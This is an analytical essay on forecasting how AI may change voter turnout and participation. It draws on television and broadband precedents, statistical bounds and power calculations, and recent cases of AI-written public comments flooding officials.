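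For example, the condition might be whether a television station carries enough local news to replace what people stop reading. In Canada, Bühler and Dickens found that turnout fell by about 2.1 points in districts with public stations, which carried too little local news to do this. Turnout did not change detectably in districts with private stations, which carried enough. In a country where 30% of voters receive only national programmes, the formula gives a fall of 0.3 × 2.1, or about 0.6 points. If 70% do, the fall is about 1.5 points.

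Reweighting gives the wrong forecast for Norway. Norwegian state television carried national news and little about local politics, so the Canadian figures predict a fall of 2.1 points, but turnout rose. Norwegians kept reading newspapers, which the forecast did not account for. Adding newspaper reading as a second condition would not fix the forecast, because reweighting cannot estimate an effect for a group that the original study never observed. Newspaper circulation fell in Canadian cities with either kind of station, so the Canadian data include no group that got national television and kept reading the local paper.

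The formula also requires $x$ to be the same treatment in both settings. A forecaster can use it to estimate television's effect in another country from the Canadian results, but not to estimate a chatbot's effect. Setting the share of local news in the Canadian results to the share chatbots provide gives an estimate for Canadian television with different programmes. That estimate leaves out any effect of answering people's questions individually, because no Canadian district had a system that did this.

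Once good evidence about chatbots exists, transport would be useful for applying it from one place to another. Suppose a chatbot in a trial raises turnout by 2 points among people who follow local news and lowers it by 1 point among those who don't. If 60% of participants follow local news, the average effect is +0.8 points. In a country where only 30% do, it is −0.1 points. A trial that recruits people interested in politics could therefore show a rise in turnout when the effect on the whole electorate would be a fall. Reporting results separately for each group would let other researchers correct for this.

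### What the data show without assumptions

A forecaster who used only surveys and voting records, without any of these assumptions, could learn almost nothing about AI's effect on turnout. The economist Charles Manski worked out how much can be learned without such assumptions.

Suppose half of adults use chatbots, and that 45% of users and 55% of non-users vote. These figures are invented. To find the effect of chatbots we need to know what turnout would be if everybody used them and if nobody did. Let $p$ be the share of users, $D$ equal 1 for users, and $Y(1)$ equal 1 if a person would vote while using a chatbot. Then turnout if everybody used chatbots is

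$$E[Y(1)] = p\,E[Y(1) \mid D=1] + (1-p)\,E[Y(1) \mid D=0]$$

We observe that current chatbot users contribute 0.5 × 45%, or 22.5 points, to turnout. We never observe how non-users would vote if they had chatbots, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points. Turnout with universal use therefore lies between 22.5% and 72.5%. By the same reasoning, turnout with no chatbots lies between 27.5% and 77.5%. The effect of chatbots is the difference between these two turnout rates, so it lies between −55 and +45 points.

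Whatever the survey results, the interval is 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. A larger survey would estimate its endpoints more precisely but would not make it narrower.

Assumptions narrow the range, but the conclusion can be no more credible than they are. Assuming that chatbots never stop anybody from voting gives a range of 0 to +45 points, but it excludes negative effects only because the assumption rules them out. Treating AI as another rollout like the past ones gives −9.6 to +6.5 points. This assumption is easier to defend because it allows for a positive or negative effect and the limits come from evidence, though it could still be wrong.

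### Testing the method on history

One way to judge a forecasting method is to test it on past cases. In 1950, a forecaster looking for a precedent for television would have chosen radio, because it was a broadcast medium in nearly every home and many of the same companies ran both. Radio had raised turnout, so the forecaster would have predicted that television would too, but television lowered it.

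Television's record then suggested that later media would do further harm. At the end of his 2006 paper, Gentzkow noted that cable, video games, DVDs and the internet had given people still more ways to spend their leisure time. He wrote that it "would not be surprising" if they had led to more crowding out of political engagement, while cautioning that a conclusive answer would need detailed study. Taken as a prediction that broadband would lower turnout, this did about as well as a coin toss:

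| Broadband rollout | Change in turnout, in points | Did turnout fall? |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 2004–2008 | −3.6 | Yes |
| England, 2006–2010 | Down, size uncertain | Yes |
| Italy, 2006–2008 | −7 | Yes |
| Italy, 2013 | +1.9, not significant | No |
| Norway, 2003–2007 | +1.3 | No |
| Trento, 2013 | +3.3 | No |

The estimate for East Germany is too imprecise to count either way, and the gains in Norway and in Poy and Schüller's study of Trento are uncertain. Norway's cable rollout fits the expectation better, because turnout in municipal elections fell.

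Gentzkow wrote about political engagement, which is broader than turnout, and the evidence on it is also mixed. Faster internet drew people in Britain away from parties and voluntary groups, but Germans with broadband volunteered more, and social networks increased protest.

Italy is the hardest case for any forecast from precedent, because broadband's effect on turnout reversed while the country and the medium stayed the same. Someone who measured the effect perfectly in 2008 would have predicted continued losses. Campante and colleagues attribute the reversal to the Five Star Movement. A forecast of AI's effect in ten years would have to predict what parties and movements will do with it.

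Other effects lasted longer. When Bühler and Dickens extended their Canadian data from 1958 to 1968, television's overall effect on turnout was still negative and about the same size, although after 1958 they could no longer tell which viewers had only public television. In Norway, a municipality's broadband coverage in the year before an election predicted its turnout, but its coverage before the previous election did not. Ellingsen and colleagues suggest that broadband affected turnout through fairly quick changes, such as in what people read, rather than slow social ones. Forecasters can't tell from these results which pattern a new medium will follow.

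Forecasts based on content might have worked better, but it is easy to pick out the right facts once the results are known. A forecaster in 1950 could have compared programme schedules and correctly concluded that people who moved from radio to television would hear less about politics. A forecaster in Norway in 2000 could have noted that the public broadcaster and local newspapers were strong and likely to go online. But nobody in 1950 could have known how far newspaper reading would fall, and a forecaster who expected people to keep their newspapers might have predicted a gain.

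Past media are a better guide to the size of AI's effect on turnout than to its direction. If a forecaster in 2000 had used the preferred estimate of television's total effect, 5.6 points, as a limit on broadband's effect in either direction, four of the six estimates in the table would have fallen within it. The exceptions are Italy in 2006–2008, at −7 points, and England, where the full effect is an extrapolation. A limit of 9.5 points, Gentzkow's largest estimate for television, would also have included Italy.

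### A range for the next decade

If people keep using AI about as much as they do now, it will probably change turnout by less than one percentage point in either direction. That limit is about twice the loss that television's rate would predict from 20 minutes of use a day. If AI becomes as large a part of people's lives as television or broadband did, the prediction interval of about −10 to +6 points is a better guide.

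Within that interval, six percentage points either way is a reasonable working limit for a decade. This is slightly more than the preferred estimate of television's total effect after about two decades, and only two broadband estimates exceed it, the early Italian one and the English extrapolation. The limit is a judgement, not a statistical guarantee, and it excludes effects that reach every part of a country at once.

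Neither calculation establishes whether AI will raise or lower turnout. The average of the five rollouts is negative, but its standard error is nearly as large as the average, and a single Norwegian regression changes the estimate noticeably. The time calculation is negative only because it starts from television's effect, which was negative. Starting from radio's effect would make it positive.

Effects of this size would also be hard to see in national election results. Between 1940 and 2000, the highest and lowest turnouts in American off-year elections outside the South differed by 16 points, and in presidential elections by 18. A loss of 0.4 points would be indistinguishable from the effects of close races, unpopular candidates and changes in the voting age. Even a loss of six points over ten years could look like an ordinary decline unless researchers could compare it with turnout in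 places or among people less exposed to AI.

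## What past rollouts cannot show about AI

The limit of six points either way comes from media that carried programmes, web pages and messages between people. AI differs from those media in ways that could push participation outside that limit. It writes on people's behalf, its makers can change it for every user at once, it improves every few months, and it may disrupt jobs far more than broadband did. Earlier rollouts provide little evidence of the size of these effects, but recent cases give some idea of their direction.

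### Comments written with AI

In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District in Southern California voted 7 to 5 against charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The district covers more than 17 million residents, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, and had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. It received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules before the vote, although an agenda item usually attracts a handful. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for campaigns.

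District staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the message. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of false comments could be from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick said it had contacted more than half a million people, so a response rate of only 4% would have been enough to produce the comments. Nobody has established what AI did in the campaign, and state lawmakers asked the attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

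Agency insiders thought the emails had influenced the board. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge any ban on gas appliances in court, and the consultant behind the campaign said almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. The margin was two votes, so any of these could have changed the result.

Murray reports in *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist* that the head of a property company pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to the London nightclub Heaven from invented neighbours. He received a conditional discharge and had to pay about £110.

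Real people also use AI to write to officials, which can make mass letter campaigns harder to process. According to GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the US government's auditors, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) received 44,821 comments on a 2023 proposal about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Some commenters said they had used AI, and others complained that AI-written submissions would crowd theirs out. When a campaign sends thousands of copies of one letter, software can group them and officials can answer them together. Letters written with AI are worded differently even when they make the same point, and the IRS must consider every unique comment. Reading all the comments on the 2023 proposal at two minutes each would take one person about 37 working weeks.

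IRS officials told GAO that the comments did not substantially change their timetable, because they had enough staff at the time. But the agency had no policy on AI-written comments and no way to identify them, and it had used its near-duplicate detection software on only about five tax regulations. Better software may not be enough. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for testing AI on comments about federal rules, notes that AI rewrites defeat a common method for finding near-duplicates and that reliable detection remains an open problem.

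English councils face similar difficulties. The Local Government Association's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* reports that councils are receiving more AI-written planning comments, some of which cite invented policies or court cases. Officials can also use AI to read comments. In MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), the UK housing ministry describes pilots in which a tool called PlanAI helped planners handle large volumes of responses, though it worked best with professional oversight.

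The main lesson for forecasters is that the number of comments and letters could rise without more people taking part. Such counts were unreliable even without AI. Marcum and Haddad (2026) showed in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that one commenter on the American government's website could claim to represent up to 999,999 people. Their test raised the count on one proposal from 310 to more than a million. The government removed the question that allowed this in September 2026, after reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a research-grants rule that had received about 164,000.

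The effect of a flood of comments depends on whether officials consider their number or only their substance. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that American law requires federal agencies to consider the substance of comments but not their volume. But members of a local board may take 20,000 emails as a sign of what voters want.

AI cannot inflate turnout so easily, because election offices check voters against a register. But it could reduce turnout by helping people challenge voters' registrations. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes EagleAI, a tool that American activists use to make such challenges, sometimes on weak evidence. Activists could file so many challenges just before a deadline that officials have no time to review them. Neither television nor broadband threatened turnout in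 this way, so their rollouts cannot show how large the effect might be.

### One update for every user

In 1950s Canada, what television viewers learned about local politics depended on who owned the nearest station. A chatbot company, by contrast, can change overnight what all its users learn. Around February 2026, for example, Google began replacing its AI summaries for many election questions with plain links.

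Companies could raise turnout by having their chatbots remind every user to vote. If the reminder worked as well as Resistbot's, turnout among users would rise by 1.8 points. About half of American adults use chatbots, so turnout among all adults would rise by 0.9 points, almost the whole one-point limit for AI at current levels of use. But Facebook's reminder without friends' faces had no effect, so the true gain could be close to zero.

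Companies also release better models every few months, whereas television news changed much more slowly. Summerfield and colleagues cite a test in which more than half of leading models' answers to practical questions about voting in the United States were inaccurate. In early 2026, States United found no factual errors in 402 answers. The two tests used different questions and scoring, but any 2024 estimate of chatbots' effect is based on products that most people no longer use.

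In the standard regression, this means that $\beta$ is no longer one number:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta_{v(t)} D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $v(t)$ is the version in use at time $t$. Say that one version lowers turnout by 2 points and its successor raises it by 2. A study that gives both periods equal weight would find no effect, which is wrong for both versions and no guide to the next one. Researchers could estimate the two separately only if an election took place under each, and several versions may come and go between two national elections.

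Better AI answers could raise or lower turnout. They should teach people more about a candidate per minute, but they also give them less reason to read the local newspaper.

### Jobs, incomes and influence

Broadband raised income inequality in Norway, but this seems to have had little to do with its effect on turnout. AI could change incomes much more. Summerfield and colleagues note that AI may displace administrative and creative workers, but that early studies found it helped less skilled workers catch up with more skilled ones. Inequality could therefore rise or fall.

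Even a large loss of jobs might have a modest direct effect on turnout. To take invented figures, if a tenth of adults lost their jobs and became 10 percentage points less likely to vote, turnout would fall by 1 point. The political reaction could be larger, and could raise participation instead. Mobile phones increased protest in Africa only when economies were doing badly, and Italy's Five Star Movement grew during a financial crisis. Mass unemployment among people who can already organise online might lead more of them to protest and vote.

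Voting could also matter less even if turnout stayed the same. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and economies have served people's interests because they needed people to take part. A state that got most of its money from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to look after its citizens, and citizens who could not threaten to stop working would have less power to make it do so. The argument depends on whether free elections alone would keep such a government responsive. Television and broadband cannot settle this, because neither replaced human workers on the scale this scenario assumes.

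### AI as a moderator

AI can also help groups reach decisions. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024. Each member of a group writes down their opinion privately, and the system drafts a statement that it predicts the group will endorse. Summerfield and colleagues review a study of this kind in which participants preferred the AI's statements to ones that people had written and moved towards a common position.

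A single statement can leave out a minority's view. In another study in the review, a language model instead wrote several statements, using a formal definition of fair representation to make sure they covered the group's range of opinions. Language models also widened the range of ideas that women contributed when mixed groups of Afghans discussed contentious subjects.

These studies measured agreement and the quality of discussion, but did not establish whether participants became more active afterwards or whether a government acted on what they said. Few people would take part at first. If a country with 50 million adults held a thousand AI-moderated assemblies of 100 people each year, 0.2% of adults would take part. Better decisions could still benefit everyone else, so this kind of AI seems more likely to improve democratic capacity than to raise participation.

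PlanAI is closer to everyday government because it works on responses that the public has already sent in. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that newer models could summarise the opinions of thousands of people at once. But officials might act on the summary without reading the responses, and a summary can omit or distort what people meant.

### Four views of AI and democracy

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. Nearly half the world's population could vote in 2023 and 2024, and the predicted wave of AI-driven manipulation did not decide the results. The paper's main explanation is that mass persuasion is hard with any tool. Americans spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 election cycle, yet a review of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate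 people chose in general elections. An eight-month online campaign aimed at 2 million voters had only a small effect on turnout.

The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, in which hidden persuasion hardly changed opinions, supports them. But evidence on persuasion does not settle how AI will affect turnout, because early American television seems to have lowered turnout without having to persuade anyone. The 2024 elections also took place before many of today's users had started using chatbots, so they are a weak guide to elections in 2030.

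Summerfield and colleagues take a more balanced view in work they later revised and published as *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy* (2025). They divide AI's effects into what citizens know, how elections and government work in practice, and whether principles such as accountability survive, and they list both gains and risks for each. For example, chatbots might mislead voters or inform them, and officials might blame AI for their decisions or use it to answer citizens faster.

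Some of these risks look smaller on the evidence. Three studies found no significant gain in persuasion from tailoring AI messages to the reader, and chatbots' answers on voting have improved. The risk that AI will overwhelm officials looks more serious since the California comments. But the review does not estimate the size of any of these effects, so a forecaster cannot add them up to predict whether participation will rise or fall.

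David Altman's *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) is more pessimistic. It examines citizens' initiatives, in which people who collect enough signatures can force a public vote. Altman sees these as safety valves for discontent, provided that voters debate the question and unions, charities and community groups are strong enough to take part. AI can draft the law, find likely signatories and write the campaign, so initiatives should become cheaper and more frequent. Altman fears that personalised messages will replace public debate and that community groups will be unable to keep up.

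The evidence for the first half of his argument is fairly good. According to Summerfield and colleagues, in 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law written entirely by a language model. In Hackenburg's experiments, chatbots persuaded people to sign petitions, though the researchers paid participants to have the conversations. Broadband weakened British parties and voluntary groups, so community groups may be fragile too.

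His claim that personalised messages will be far more persuasive is weaker, given the three studies of tailoring. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) suggests another route, in which groups of AI agents join online communities and create a false impression of consensus. This might work even if no single message were persuasive, but the paper is a warning about what such systems could do and does not measure their effect on voters.

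Altman proposes labels for AI-generated political content, penalties for fake grassroots campaigns, and a mandatory delay between an initiative qualifying for the ballot and the vote. The delay looks the most dependable because it works even when nobody can tell who wrote what. Labels rely on hidden marks, which he acknowledges newer models can remove. Penalties depend on prosecutors finding the culprit, as they did in London.

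*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls AI transformative but argues that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how quickly it transforms society. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes a related argument and compares AI with electricity and the internet. This view fits the Italian case, where a new party needed years to win votes through broadband. It also fits the IRS, which had no policy on AI-written comments more than two years after it received them.

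Slow institutions delay only the effects that need their cooperation. A council has to choose and test a tool like PlanAI before it can read comments faster, but a campaign can send it 20,000 emails without its agreement. The harms could therefore come before the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Their view supports forecasting a small effect on turnout over the next few years, but gives no reason to expect the effect to stay small once parties, newspapers and governments have adapted.

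### Looking for AI's licence freeze

The best evidence on television's effects came from accidents that delayed it in some places. AI has also had a few delays. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. Researchers could use the suspension to study quick changes, such as in visits to news sites. But it covered all of Italy, so they would have to compare Italians with people in other countries, and some Italians could get around the block. Four weeks is also too short to study slower effects, such as newspapers closing or parties changing how they campaign.

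Companies have also launched chatbots in some countries before others. Anthropic opened Claude to the American public in 2023 and to the European Union in 2024. By then, Europeans who wanted a chatbot could already use ChatGPT, so Claude's arrival probably changed their total AI use very little. Countries where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, such as China and Russia, are poor comparisons for democracies.

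Fergusson and Molina used Facebook's releases in new languages to study protest, because each release opened the network to a new group of people. Chatbots could answer in many languages from the start, though less well in some than in others. Researchers could instead compare speakers of different languages before and after a new model greatly improved chatbots' answers in one of those languages. They would need to measure that improvement and check that the people affected did not already use chatbots in English.

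If everyone in a country got a free chatbot subscription at once, year effects would remove its nationwide impact from any comparison within that country. Comparing the country with its neighbours would leave very few cases. The subscriptions would also mostly upgrade people who already used the free version, which might affect their politics less than getting a chatbot for the first time.

AI licences for schools are more promising if some schools get them years before others. Researchers could then use voting records to compare former pupils' turnout at their first election. Schools that sign up early may have richer pupils or keener teachers, so the best design would choose the order by lottery. But pupils without a licence can still use free chatbots, so a licence might only slightly change how much pupils use AI.

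### How small an effect could researchers detect?

That small difference in use is a serious problem for any study of places. Imagine that 200 towns get a programme that increases AI use and 200 similar towns do not. Turnout changes from one election to the next, and these changes have a standard deviation of 3 points across towns. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, the difference between the two groups must be at least

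$$2.8 \times 3 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{200}} = 0.84 \text{ points}$$

If the programme raises the share of people who use AI by only 10 points, the smallest detectable effect per user is 0.84 divided by 0.10, or 8.4 points. That exceeds the working limit of six points for AI's effect on the whole electorate over a decade. A larger difference in use makes the test much easier:

| Difference in AI use between the groups | Smallest detectable effect per user | Towns needed in each group to detect 2 points per user |
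|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 8.4 points | 3,528 |
| 25 points | 3.4 points | 565 |
| 50 points | 1.7 points | 142 |
| 100 points | 0.84 points | 36 |

The study in the first row would need more than 7,000 towns, over twice the number of counties in Gentzkow's study. Falck and colleagues also had a small difference in broadband coverage, 14 points, but they had 3,333 municipalities. Assuming the same 3-point spread and two equal groups, a study of that size could detect an effect of about 2.1 points, less than the 3.4 points they found.

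Studying more towns would not remove bias. If turnout in the 200 towns with the programme was already falling by half a point relative to the others, dividing by the small difference in AI use (0.10) would turn that decline into a false effect of −5 points per user. Chiu and colleagues found that many political science studies could not rule out trends of this kind.

An effect would be easier to detect in a trial that assigns AI to individuals. With turnout at about 60%, detecting a 1-percentage-point effect would take roughly 75,000 people if everyone in one group used a chatbot and nobody in the other did. If the groups' use differed by 50 percentage points, it would take about 300,000. A chatbot company could reach that scale by randomly giving some users an election feature and matching them to voting records, as Facebook did. Like other trials of individuals, this would not measure any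 effect on local newspapers.
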